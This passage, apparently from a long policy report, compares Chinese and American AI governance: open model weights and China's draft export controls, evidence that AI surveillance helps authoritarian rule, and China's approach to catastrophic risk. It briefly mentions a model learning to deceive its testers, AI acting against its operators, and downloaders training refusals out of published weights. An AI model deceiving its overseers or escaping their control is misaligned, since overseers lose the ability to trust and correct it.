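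If a company trains a diagnostic tool on records from such a scheme, the operator may collect a fee, the company can sell the tool, and patients may get better diagnoses. If the records have been properly anonymised, the privacy law no longer applies and patients have no say in how they are used. The city decides which company gets the licence, so a company that wants it renewed has a reason to stay on good terms with officials. If the police want a patient's file, the hospital has to cooperate, and the patient may never know.

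American patients don't get a share of the profits either. Hospitals can sell records without consent once they have removed the identifying details. The federal privacy rule for health care also lets a hospital disclose a named patient's records for national security, but doesn't require it to. Thousands of hospitals and insurers own the records separately, which makes it harder for a developer to assemble a large dataset and for an official to search one.

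The US federal government holds records of people on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. In 2025 the Trump administration gave immigration officers access to them. Patients had supplied the information to get treatment, and nobody asked their permission to share it. A group of states sued, and in August a federal judge in San Francisco blocked the use of their residents' data for immigration enforcement. In December the judge allowed the government to share basic details such as addresses, but not medical information. The states won only in part, but they made a federal department defend its plan in public, which a Chinese province could not do to a ministry in Beijing.

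A court can stop an agency from sharing more records, but it has much less control over a model already trained on the records the agency shared earlier. Deleting those records does not change the model's weights, so a developer may have to retrain the model to remove what it learned. This also gives governments a reason to ban the export of models trained on sensitive state data.

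## What happens to state control when model weights are published?

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer withdraw the model, monitor how people use it or stop them from removing its refusals. The developer's government loses the same powers, because it mostly acts through the developer. Both still have some control over the next model. In October 2026 Beijing proposed export rules that would formalise its control over China's largest models, although a developer that publishes its weights openly would get a licence almost automatically.

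### What the developer gives up

Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and had put the weights on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The model became the strongest Chinese one available for download. In the roughly two weeks between the launch and the upload, Moonshot could have withheld the weights, or officials could have ordered it to. An order today could close Moonshot's service and make it delete its Hugging Face page, but wouldn't affect a copy on a server in Brazil.

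Moonshot also can't see what the Brazilian copy is doing. On its own service, it can read requests, close accounts and give a customer's messages to the police. It has no records of how the Brazilian copy is used, so it has none to give the Chinese police.

How well a model's refusals survive publication depends on how the developer built them. Filters on the developer's own service don't apply to copies run elsewhere. Refusals that come from fine-tuning are part of the weights, but anyone who downloads the weights can train them away. The American search company Perplexity did this in February 2025, when it published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that answers questions about Chinese politics. Gaps in the training data last longest, because the new user has to work out what is missing and then teach it to the model. A developer that worries about misuse therefore has to act before it publishes.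 Moonshot did some of this with K3.1 Pro by cutting hacking data before it released the weights, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

Publishing model weights loosens state control inside China too. The filing rules cover only services offered to the public, so a Chinese company or university can run a downloaded model for its own staff without a filing or the developer's filters.

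### What it keeps

Few people can run a model as large as Kimi K3 themselves. Its weights take up 1.56 terabytes, and an Nvidia B300 chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, so six chips would hold the weights but leave little room for anything else. A server with eight chips has about 2.3 terabytes of memory, but costs about 19 million yuan ($2.8 million) in China. Most people will therefore use a copy that someone else hosts. The developer can sell access to one, but other cloud companies can too, perhaps at a lower price, so the developer has no monopoly.

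The company also keeps nearly everything it needs to make the next model. Publishing the weights releases the end product of training, but the data, much of the training code and the knowledge of what didn't work usually stay with the company. A foreign laboratory can download and adapt K3, but would have a hard time training K4. The company's reputation also carries over, since developers who liked one Kimi model will probably try the next.

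After a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, the government still has power over the company and its staff. It can approve or block a share listing, restrict engineers' travel and forbid the next release.

### How many people abroad use Chinese models?

Download figures for Chinese open models are hard to interpret. The models have passed 10 billion downloads worldwide, according to industry ministry data in *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026), an article in the Communist Party's main newspaper, 人民日报. That is more than one download for every person on Earth, so it isn't a count of users. A server may download the same files every time it restarts, while a cloud company may download a model once and serve a million people with it. The total also includes downloads within China.

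Traffic is closer to a measure of work done. OpenRouter is a service that passes developers' requests to whichever model they choose. In the week of 9 to 15 November, Chinese models processed 119.1 trillion tokens on it, ranking first for the 29th week running. This is impressive because OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily. But the figure excludes companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and anyone running a downloaded copy privately. OpenRouter is also a small part of the market. Chinese models process about 17 trillion tokens a day on it, while China's total daily use, according to the same article, has passed 500 trillion.

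Another possible measure is the number of derived models, which other people make by adapting an existing model. Huang Qi, Party secretary of a state research institute, told 人民日报 that Chinese models lead on this measure as well, though the article gives no number. A count of derived models would show that people are building on a model as well as trying it out. But it would count a slightly compressed copy the same as a national project, and it would leave out private versions, such as one a bank keeps to itself.

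One national project is SEA-LION v4, which Singapore's AI programme released in late 2025 for the languages of Southeast Asia. The programme built it on Alibaba's Qwen. Singapore has close ties with the United States and could have used an American open model, so its choice is better evidence of foreign demand than higher download totals would be. Those totals don't separate foreign users from Chinese ones or measure how much of the world's AI work runs on Chinese models.

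### Announcement No. 48

The limits on foreign access that officials discussed with companies in July were still vague. Li (2026), in *US-China AI rivalry, part 2*, reported that the government was weighing controls on weights, training data and chip designs. On 16 October, the commerce and science ministries published a formal proposal, Announcement No. 48, which would add to China's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence.

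China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) explained the draft revision of the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports in *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*. The draft lists 40 technologies; 23 concern AI, and the rest concern solar power and biomedicine. It would prohibit the export of 14 and restrict the export of the other 26.

The prohibited class includes AI that writes and mutates malicious code, the core technology of large models trained on "core data" (the most sensitive class in Chinese data law), and high-performance agents for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. The magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣智慧, 2026) sets out the main thresholds for the restricted class.

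| Technology | Restricted if |
|---|---|
| Large models | Training took at least 10²⁶ operations, or the model has at least 2 trillion weights, or it ranks in the world's top ten, or it learned from "important data" (the class below core data) |
| Agents | They can plan chains of 20 or more steps, or coordinate 60 or more agents at once, or choose among 200 or more outside tools, each at a set level of accuracy |
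| Computing clusters | They link 10,000 or more AI chips |

Under the exemptions, a company can still sell foreigners access to a restricted model through an app, a website or an API (a connection that lets other software send the model requests), because the technology stays in China. The controls also don't cover technology already in the public domain. A company that wants to publish restricted AI technology as open source would need a licence but would get one automatically, and the ministry says this should happen almost as soon as the company applies. Companies that put a restricted model on their own cloud servers abroad would also get an automatic licence. Installing an unpublished restricted model on a foreign customer's machines would need a licence that isn't automatic.

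One part of the announcement has been in force since 16 October. Companies must register with the commerce ministry before they export any technology on the draft list. The duty applies when they transfer ownership abroad, license the technology for use abroad or come under a foreign owner's control, and the ministry can add other cases. Companies must judge for themselves whether they are covered.

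The clause on foreign owners would have covered Manus's sale to Meta. 荣智慧 thinks that case was a major reason Beijing moved towards a standing rule. A published list is more predictable than blocking a sale after the parties have agreed on it.

Moonshot's release of K3.1 Pro on 5 November was the first obvious test of the registration duty. The company describes it as a ["3T-class" model](), well over the size threshold, and an open licence by definition permits use abroad, so the duty, read literally, seems to cover it. It is unclear whether Moonshot registered, and the ministry has not named any registered companies in its answers to reporters.

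Consultation on the draft closed on 15 November. Six days later, People's Daily praised K3.1 Pro's release, which doesn't suggest that officials were unhappy with it. It is unclear how far the final catalogue will differ from the draft. The registration duty continues until that catalogue takes effect.

### A new Kimi and a new DeepSeek

Suppose the draft rule becomes final without changes, Moonshot trains a new model the size of Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, and DeepSeek trains one the size of V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion.

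Moonshot's model is over the limit of 2 trillion, so it is restricted however well it performs. DeepSeek's is below the limit but could still be restricted under one of the other tests.

The compute test probably wouldn't catch it. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each weight in use, for each token of text. Kimi K2 uses 3.2% of its weights at a time. If the two new models do the same, Moonshot's uses about 90 billion weights and DeepSeek's about 51 billion. Suppose both learn from 36 trillion tokens, the amount that 人民日报 gives for SEA-LION v4:

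Moonshot: 6 × 90 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations

DeepSeek: 6 × 51 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations

Both figures are well below 10²⁶. They exclude post-training, which can add a good deal, but it would have to raise Moonshot's total fivefold and DeepSeek's ninefold to reach the threshold. With the compute Chinese laboratories have had so far, the size limit is the stricter of the two tests.

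DeepSeek's model is more likely to be restricted for its ranking. 荣智慧 puts V4 Pro in the world's top ten, so a better successor might also qualify for restriction. Rank is an awkward test for a rule that companies apply to themselves, because it depends on the index used and can change in the week between finishing a model and publishing it.

What happens next depends on how the company wants to release the model.

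| What the company does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Hosts it in China and sells access abroad | Not a technology export |
| Publishes the weights | Automatic licence |
| Runs it on its own cloud servers abroad | Can get an automatic licence |
| Installs unpublished weights on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence, which officials may refuse |
| Sells the technology to a foreign company | Ordinary licence, which officials may refuse |

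The licence requirement does not affect Kimi K3 and V4 Pro themselves, because their weights are already public. Chan (2026), in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, correctly notes that K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max are over the size limit, but this could mislead because the limit matters only for unpublished versions. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 also has over 2 trillion weights, and Baidu has kept it closed, so transferring it abroad would need a licence.

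The strictest rules thus apply to private transfers, which give one foreign buyer something its competitors don't get. Publishing the same weights for everyone, including the American military, requires only a formality. This difference makes more sense if Beijing mainly wants to stop foreign companies from buying up Chinese laboratories and regards open models as good for China, since it makes little sense as a way to keep Chinese technology from China's rivals.

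### Whom does openness serve?

The simplest explanation for the open releases is commercial. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, reports that many Chinese developers keep their models open to gain users, and links their strategy to American chip controls and tight financing. Moonshot's experience fits this explanation. It didn't have the capacity to serve everyone who wanted K3, but once it published the weights, other companies could serve those users on their own chips. Moonshot earned less from them than it would have as the only host, but it couldn't have served them itself. Baidu kept its flagship closed while Moonshot and DeepSeek published theirs, which suggests that companies make this choice themselves.

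Xi Jinping told the Shanghai conference in July that the world should "encourage open source", and in his next point called for AI to stay secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warned against treating the first remark as settled policy and argued that China had not yet decided how to balance the two aims. The October draft still doesn't really settle this. It lets open releases continue but requires developers to get a licence before uploading a model, and officials who grant licences automatically this year could start examining applications next year. Catherine Thorbecke similarly argues in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing is letting the supply continue while making clear that it can cut it off.

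Some see the releases as a way of extending Chinese influence. Thorbecke says the world has got "hooked" on cheap Chinese models and that start-ups and research institutes are especially exposed. The commerce ministry promises easier technology exports for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China proposed, so officials evidently see access as something to trade for goodwill. The models also carry some of China's political limits abroad, and most users will never retrain a model to remove them. Liu and colleagues found that the models refuse some requests even about foreign democracies.

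Published weights are a weak means of pressure, though. If Beijing stopped all new releases tomorrow, SEA-LION would keep working. Singapore would lose the upgrades, which matters because models are out of date within a year, but it would have months to move to another base model. A country that relied on Moonshot's hosted service could lose access the same day. If Beijing wanted other countries to depend on it, it would do better to keep its models closed and cheap.

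Publishing model weights gives more power to users anywhere who have engineers and servers. They can keep sensitive records on their own premises, adapt the model to a neglected language, and ignore the terms of service of Chinese and American companies. Foreign security ministries gain the same freedom as hospitals. An individual with a laptop can run only the small models.

Chinese companies seem to publish their model weights mainly for commercial reasons, and Beijing probably accepts this in large part because it gains influence. So far, both motives favor publishing. They would conflict if a Chinese laboratory took a clear lead and had enough chips to serve the world, because the company would then earn more by closing its model. Whether officials objected would help show how much they value the influence.

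### Closed American models

The leading American companies can still shut off access to their models, a power Moonshot gives up by publishing its weights. Anthropic could carry out Washington's June order within hours because the weights of the two models were on servers it controlled. If it had published them, the order would have had almost no effect. A firm in Singapore that builds its product on Claude therefore depends on decisions by both Anthropic and the US Commerce Department. If the firm runs a downloaded copy of Kimi instead, neither Moonshot nor Beijing can turn the model off, though Washington still has some influence over whether the firm can buy more Nvidia chips to run it.

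Developers sometimes can't see how their closed models are used, as happened with Claude at the Pentagon. Some American companies also publish the weights of some models, as OpenAI did with two smaller ones in August 2025. But no American company has recently published its best model, so the difference between the United States and China is largest among the most capable models.

The Chinese draft has the same compute threshold as a rule the Biden administration issued in January 2025, and a similar exemption for published weights. The American rule would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Trump administration dropped it that May, before companies had to comply.

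The Chinese process was, unexpectedly, more open in this case than the one behind Washington's June order. Beijing published numerical thresholds, listed exemptions and took comments for a month, while Washington sent one company a letter that it has never released. Beijing also says it consulted the main companies beforehand, and the result spares open releases and foreign customers, the two things they most wanted to keep. This is little evidence of how Chinese officials would treat a developer that disputed a refused licence.

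## Does AI help authoritarian governments stay in power?

AI probably helps authoritarian governments stay in power, but the best evidence covers only one use. Facial recognition bought by police in Chinese cities between 2014 and 2020 made protests less likely. Nobody has yet shown the same for language models, which many Chinese police forces adopted in 2025 and which any secret police force can now download. The main counterargument is that frightened people produce misleading data, so a ruler's AI may miss the threats that matter most. This seems to reduce the benefit to rulers but not eliminate it.

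### The ruler's information problem

A ruler who wants to prevent a revolt needs to know who might join one. But people who expect punishment for criticism keep quiet or pretend to be loyal, so the more a government frightens people, the less it knows about what they think. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma. East Germany's regime collapsed within weeks in 1989, even though its secret police, the Stasi, had almost 100,000 employees and at least half a million informants for 16 million people (Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright, *How Technology Strengthens Autocracy*).

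*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) divides a regime's opponents into radicals, who start protests, and moderates, who might join them. If officials can't tell the two apart, their best option is to keep everyone fairly content by spending money on things like welfare and farm investment. This won't satisfy the radicals, but it keeps the moderates from joining them, and radicals rarely succeed alone. Once surveillance identifies the radicals, arresting them is cheaper than providing benefits to everyone.

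Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a police system that Beijing began funding in 2001. It started with population databases, identity tracking and internet monitoring, and later added street cameras. Counties completed their systems at different times, so Xu could compare changes in counties that had finished with changes in those that had not. Counties with completed systems spent more on public security and less on welfare, agriculture and other public goods. They also arrested more political activists.

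Beijing may have given the system first to counties where it expected trouble, which would also explain the arrests. Xu's statistical checks reduce this worry but can't remove it, because they adjust only for recorded differences between counties. Much of the early system also used little AI. If the result is right, people in a dictatorship can become worse off when their government understands them better.

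### Protests, thunderstorms and police contracts

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) took 9,267 protests, public demands and political threats in China from a database of news reports covering 2014 to 2020, and matched them by place and date with police contracts for facial recognition. Local police bought more facial recognition after a quarter with more unrest than usual. An increase in unrest of one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity varies) led to an increase in purchases of about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

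A booming city might have both more protests and more money for police technology, without one causing the other. The researchers therefore needed something that affects police purchases only through protests, and they used the weather. On a day when people are protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm can keep a crowd from gathering in a particular city. An algorithm chose the combinations of 18 weather measures and unrest elsewhere that best predicted local unrest. Using only the unrest that these combinations predicted, the researchers found a larger effect on police purchases, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

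The weather also helped them test whether the technology works. They could not just compare cities with and without it, because police buy it where they expect trouble. They asked instead whether weather that favours protest produces less of it in cities that already have more police AI:

unrest = a × (police AI) + b × (protest weather) + c × (protest weather × police AI) + controls

Here b measures how strongly the weather affects unrest in a city with an average amount of police AI, and c measures how much that effect changes with each additional standard deviation of police AI. The estimates were 0.92 for b and −0.23 for c, so each additional standard deviation cut the effect of protest weather by about a quarter. Buying AI and high-resolution cameras together cut it by at least half, while buying cameras alone did not detectably change it.

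AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no detectable effect on unrest either. This makes it less likely that the result arose simply because cities with modern governments were calmer. But the main estimate's margin of error runs from practically no reduction in unrest to a reduction of about half, so the study is much better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. The study also counts only unrest that reached the news, and people in a quieter city may be just as angry as before.

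The companies gained as well. When a facial recognition firm won its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, it produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 48.6%. Some of these were for commercial customers such as shops, and the firm became about three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues found no sign that rival firms lost out. They conclude that repression and innovation can support each other, but they don't claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI or that its AI industry depends mainly on repression.

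### What it costs to read everyone's messages

Police can use facial recognition to identify who was in a square, but finding out what those people had been saying beforehand used to require many human readers. At the Stasi's ratio of one employee to 160 people, China would need nearly nine million employees. Keyword filters cost little to run, but they miss paraphrases and jokes. Language models can interpret messages, summarise long arguments and translate them from other languages.

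By a rough calculation, an AI model could read everything China's internet users write for about $460 million a year. China had 1.05 billion internet users in 2023. If each writes 1,000 tokens a day, or several hundred words, reading all of it would cost $1.26 million a day at $1.20 per million tokens, the price of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in January 2026. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) cites a Taiwanese estimate that China spent the equivalent of $198.5 billion on domestic security in 2019, so reading everyone's messages would add about 0.2%. The 1,000 tokens are a guess, and the calculation leaves out voice and video, collecting the messages, and the officers who would have to act on the results. But even ten times as much text would cost only about 2% of the security budget.

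China already screens some private messages automatically. In September 2025 a live microphone caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, describes a WeChat user who sent a colleague a joke about Xi and immortality. The message never arrived, and neither did the same phrase when another user tried it. A keyword filter could have blocked both messages, so the case isn't evidence that the censorship uses sophisticated technology.

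### What Chinese police, courts and censors use

Much of the recent evidence comes from *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank that the Australian government set up. The report draws on tenders, state media and official posts, and warns that both officials and vendors have reasons to exaggerate. The table separates reports of working systems from plans and claims.

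| Area | Reported in use | Planned or claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Police | Hangzhou's system matched a man on the street to a wanted fugitive, and officers arrested him within 17 minutes | A Shanghai township's 2023 tender asked for alarms when crowds gather |
| Prosecutors | Shanghai's "206 System" advises on arrest and bail | Anhui province says its newer system cuts review time by 50% to 70% |
| Courts | A Shenzhen system drafts judgments in civil and commercial cases | Shenzhen wants to extend it to all cases |
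| Prisons | A prison in Guangzhou takes roll call by facial recognition | The same system supposedly detects anger |
| Minority languages | Companies hire people who can read Uyghur and Tibetan to review posts | A state laboratory is designing a platform to monitor opinion in these languages |

Even the middle column relies mostly on the authorities' own accounts. The 206 System is an exception, because two academics got inside access to it. They found that when advising on detention or bail, it weighed more than 50 factors, including a suspect's job, assets and credit history. Prosecutors told defendants what the system recommended but not how it had reached the recommendation.

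Shanghai prosecutors have since added language models. A prosecutor has to explain why and get approval to seek probation when the model recommends prison, or to drop a case when it recommends prosecution. Both published examples make leniency harder. Chinese courts acquitted only 418 criminal defendants in 2024, so AI can't reduce the chance of acquittal much further, but it could affect who is detained before trial and how long people spend in prison.

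AI now does most of the scanning and deleting in online censorship. Human reviewers handle satire, coded language and new political subjects, and report the system's mistakes so engineers can correct them. Ryan and colleagues found that the most common salary range in more than 100 job advertisements for these reviewers was 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month ($420 to $840). Tencent and Baidu sell their screening tools to smaller companies, which makes obeying the censorship rules cheaper across the industry.

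Surveillance has gone furthest in Xinjiang, where the police used software called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to decide which Uyghurs and other Muslims to investigate. According to a police bulletin leaked to journalists, it flagged 24,412 people in the south of the region in one week of June 2017, and officials sent 15,683 people to "education and training", meaning internment camps. The software was evidently useful to the state even when it was inaccurate. Early versions wrongly marked some people as high risk, but the police had orders to follow the software without question.

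Those events are nine years old, and the newer work concerns language. Commercial Chinese models handle Uyghur and Tibetan poorly because the market is small, so the state is funding its own models. The laboratory in the table, at Minzu University in Beijing, lists "public-opinion prevention and control" as a goal and also wants to cover countries along the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. It is unclear how much of this works yet. The Human Rights Foundation, a campaign group, funded the ASPI report, but the laboratory states its aims on its own website.

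### There is no single social credit score

China has no national score that rates every citizen on their purchases, friends and opinions, though many Western accounts describe an AI system that does this. "Social credit" is a loose name for many separate records and blacklists, most of which rely more on databases and clerks than on AI. Much of it concerns whether companies pay their taxes and follow regulations. The best-known penalty stops people on a court blacklist from buying plane or high-speed train tickets. The list covers people who ignore judgments against them, usually by not paying a debt. A few cities have tried giving residents points. Ant Group's Sesame Credit, which people often confuse with the government's system, is a commercial scheme.

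The covid health code came closer to the popular picture. From 2020 to 2022, a green, yellow or red code on a person's phone could determine whether they were allowed to travel or enter a building. In 2022, local officials reportedly turned savers' codes red when savers in Henan province tried to travel to protest about frozen bank deposits.

### Can rulers' own systems mislead them?

*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues that AI may make dictators more confident and less well informed. Local officials whose careers depend on good figures falsify them, and a model trained on those figures learns the falsehoods. If the government then sends police to a district the model flags as disloyal, they will record more disloyalty there, which seems to confirm the prediction. Democracies have this problem too, but their journalists, courts and opposition parties can expose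 it. Farrell conceded in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023) that these were "plausibility claims" and pointed to a better test by the political scientist Eddie Yang.

Yang used 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo to study a model that a Chinese company used to score how politically sensitive posts are. Because people who censor themselves don't write the sentences that are most useful for training a censor's model, training on more Weibo posts hardly improved the model's accuracy. Adding uncensored posts about similar subjects by Chinese speakers on Twitter improved it significantly, but only partially solved the problem, since people outside China write differently. To keep censors from learning the coded phrases people use at home, Law advises Chinese people who use Western platforms to write plainly there.

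*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) points out that prediction also produces false alarms. Suppose one person in 10,000 is a serious opponent and a system classifies 99% of people correctly. In a city of a million, it catches 99 of the 100 opponents but also flags 9,999 innocent people, so about 99% of those it flags are innocent. Officials who raise the threshold for a flag miss more opponents, while lowering it angers more people who had been loyal.

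Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they say that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. A system that was right 99.99% of the time would flag about as many innocent people as opponents, and a second check by officers or another model can remove many false alarms. However, nobody has shown that any system predicts dissent that accurately. They argue more convincingly that AI is good at finding a person whom the police already suspect, but much worse at picking out future troublemakers from a whole population.

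There are also good replies to the argument about censored data. A large language model learns from far more than Weibo, including uncensored Chinese text from Taiwan and elsewhere outside China, so it starts with some of the data that Yang had to add. Facial recognition barely depends on people's honest opinions. During the 2022 "White Paper" protests against covid lockdowns, some people covered their faces and had no contact with the police, who still tracked them down and warned them at home. False alarms hurt a ruler only if the people harmed can make trouble. The Uyghurs whom the software wrongly flagged could not, whereas lockdowns angered people all over China.

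The White Paper protests show that surveillance has limits. They spread to several cities despite the cameras, and Beijing dropped most of its covid restrictions within weeks. Iran's government also installed AI cameras, to catch women who broke the Islamic dress code, but many women kept defying it, and in January 2026 protests broke out in all 31 provinces. Anastasopoulos and Lian attribute the regime's survival to live ammunition and foreign militias, in a crackdown that may have killed more than 30,000 people.

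The effect of surveillance on ordinary obedience may also wear off. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, argue that monitoring makes people in China follow everyday rules more carefully, but that they get used to it and reassess the risk. Surveillance AI seems most useful to a ruler in calm periods, when a few arrests can stop a small group from growing. Identifying protesters helps much less once hundreds of thousands of people are in the streets.

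### Surveillance by American police and immigration agencies

American agencies use many of the same tools, including facial recognition, cameras that read number plates, phone location data and scores that predict crime. Some American courts use COMPAS, software that estimates whether a defendant will offend again, and investigators found serious racial disparities in its scores. Chicago's police once kept a list that scored about 400,000 people on their risk of being involved in a shooting, but abandoned it in 2019 after years of criticism.

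Courts have imposed some limits. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled against Baltimore's use of planes to record people's movements across the city. Robert Williams sued after Detroit police arrested him in 2020 because of a false facial recognition match. Under a 2024 settlement, the police there can no longer arrest someone based on a match alone. A defendant in Shanghai has no comparable way to challenge the 206 System.

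US cities and voters have both tightened and loosened limits on police surveillance. San Francisco banned police use of facial recognition in 2019, but in March 2024 its voters loosened the rules on police cameras and drones. New Orleans restricted facial recognition in 2022, yet its police later received live alerts from a private network of more than 200 cameras, until the press began asking about it in 2025. That year, Austin and Evanston ended their contracts for number-plate cameras after residents objected. Congress has not passed a general law on police use of facial recognition.

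The limits are weakest in immigration enforcement, because city bans don't bind federal agents and non-citizens have fewer ways to challenge the government. In 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement gave its agents a phone app that identifies people from a photo of their face, and according to an internal document, people could not refuse a scan. The agency also paid the data company Palantir $30 million for a system to help select and track people for deportation.

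In March 2025, Axios reported that the State Department would use AI to search foreign students' social media for apparent support for Hamas and cancel the visas of students it identified. This came closer to Chinese practice because it used AI to find people by their political opinions. That September, a federal judge in Boston ruled that the administration's policy of deporting non-citizens for pro-Palestinian speech violated the First Amendment. The ruling came months after the first arrests, so it did little for people who had already left the country or stopped posting.

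Surveillance technology therefore does little to distinguish the two political systems. American police cameras can follow a protester as well as Chinese ones can. The difference is that Americans have repeatedly found out about such surveillance, sued over it or voted on it, and sometimes stopped it. These checks mostly work after the harm is done, and they depend on someone discovering the surveillance first.

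### Who buys Chinese surveillance systems?

By 2019, Huawei, China's largest maker of telecoms equipment, had installed its "Safe City" packages of cameras and police software in 700 cities across more than 100 countries, including democracies. Records of 153 Huawei projects in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017, worth about $1.6 billion, suggest that market size, demand for cheap telecoms and earlier Chinese aid affected where the equipment went more than whether a country was a democracy did. But those projects include ordinary phone and internet networks. For surveillance AI, economists have found that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to buy from China, especially in years of unrest, and that American sales show no such pattern.

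The Huawei projects led to more digital surveillance, more internet shutdowns and website blocking, and more action against people for what they had posted in autocracies, but had none of these effects in democracies. These estimates come from comparing each country that had a project with similar countries that had none. The comparison can't fully rule out that governments bought the equipment because they were already planning a crackdown.

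Some buyers also need help using what they have bought. In Uganda in 2018, Huawei engineers reportedly helped the police read the encrypted messages of Bobi Wine, a musician who was becoming the president's main rival. Huawei denied it. Leaked files that the research group InterSecLab analysed in 2025 describe Chinese censorship systems sold abroad. Law reports that these systems use AI to flag suspicious users and internet traffic, but that human analysts still review the alerts, adjust the settings and decide what to do next. A government that imports such a system also needs staff who can run it and police who will act on what it finds.

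## Which system is better placed to prevent an AI catastrophe?

The United States would probably discover a dangerous AI model sooner than China would, but China could probably keep one banned for longer. Both advantages are smaller than their supporters tend to claim. A catastrophe means death or damage on the scale of a war or a pandemic. People might cause one by using a model to make a biological weapon or attack power grids. One could also come from loss of control, where AI systems act against the wishes of the people running them and nobody can stop them.

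### Fast decisions and early warnings

The usual argument for an authoritarian government is that it can halt a project in a day and ignore the companies that object. Beijing did much the same to DiDi's apps and Ant Group's share sale. But it also backed down over limits on game spending, and its own AI ambitions give it reasons to hesitate even if nobody lobbies it. Washington can act fast too, as the June order against Fable 5 showed. The two governments probably differ more in how long they could sustain a ban. The Fable 5 order lasted 18 days, and a US ban of several years would have to survive lawsuits, lobbying and at least one election.

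The usual argument for democracy is that bad news gets out. The economist Amartya Sen observed in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no functioning democracy had ever suffered a famine. In a democracy, newspapers report hunger while there is still time to send food, and ministers who face elections have a reason to send it. China had neither check during its famine of 1958 to 1961, which killed nearly 30 million people by Sen's figure. Local officials exaggerated their harvests so much that the leadership believed it had 100 million tonnes more grain than it did at the height of the famine.

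Sen also saw the limits of this argument. India has had no famine since independence, but he and Jean Drèze calculated that its higher ordinary death rate compared with China's killed more people every eight years than China's whole famine did. A free press is good at exposing sudden, visible suffering but much worse at getting governments to act on slow or hidden harm. AI risks can be hidden, since only a few dozen people in one company may know that a model has learned to deceive its testers. For AI, the case for democracy therefore depends heavily on employees who are willing to talk and on laws that make companies report incidents.

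### The first weeks of Covid-19

On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, warned former classmates in a private chat about patients with an illness like SARS. The police made him sign a reprimand four days later. Wuhan's health officials announced a cluster of pneumonia cases on 31 December, but played down the risk that the disease was spreading between people. On 11 January a team in Shanghai published the virus's genome without permission, and officials closed its laboratory the next day for "rectification". On 14 January China's top health official privately told provincial colleagues that the outbreak was the most severe challenge since SARS, according to internal documents that the Associated Press obtained. The public learned six days later that the virus was spreading from person to person.

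Beijing then locked down Wuhan, a city of 11 million people, on 23 January. Lai and colleagues estimated in *Nature* (2020) that China would have had 66% fewer cases by the end of February if it had taken the same measures one week earlier, and 95% fewer if it had taken them three weeks earlier. The estimate assumes that officials would have ordered such drastic measures on weaker evidence, which is doubtful. Still, the case partly supports both arguments, because censorship delayed China's response and the lockdown later stopped an outbreak that most governments would have struggled to contain.

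The United States had a free press and several weeks' warning of Covid-19, but it made poor use of much of both. On 7 February 2020, President Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward that the virus was deadlier than flu, while assuring the public that it was under control. Faulty test kits hid the spread for most of the month. Trump declared a national emergency on 13 March, seven weeks after the Wuhan lockdown. Taiwan, also a democracy, had begun checking passengers from Wuhan on 31 December 2019. Early information helps only if a government uses it, and democracies vary greatly in how well they do so.

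China's strength in this case was a late but overwhelming response, which would be less useful against some AI dangers than it was against a virus. A government can close a city, but it can't recall a model's weights once people around the world have copied them.

### China's rules on severe risks

China's main statement on catastrophic AI risk is its AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee has updated every September since 2024. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing concern in version 2.0 about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. The committee wrote version 3.0 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and released it on 14 September 2026, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

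Version 3.0 grades risks more carefully and matches safeguards to the grade. State television's account, in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), describes three layers of checking, in which companies assess themselves, outside bodies verify the results and regulators make spot checks. But some basic tests for catching dangerous models are not yet routine. An official at a CAC data centre admitted on the programme that China still lacks regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' safeguards.

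The framework is guidance, and the binding rules cover little of the same ground.

| Measure | Force | What it does about severe risks |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures and filing (2023) | Binding | Requires tests against 31 risks, mostly political, legal or commercial; loss of control isn't one |
| Revised Cybersecurity Law (in force since January 2026) | Binding | Tells the state to strengthen AI risk monitoring, without specific duties for developers |
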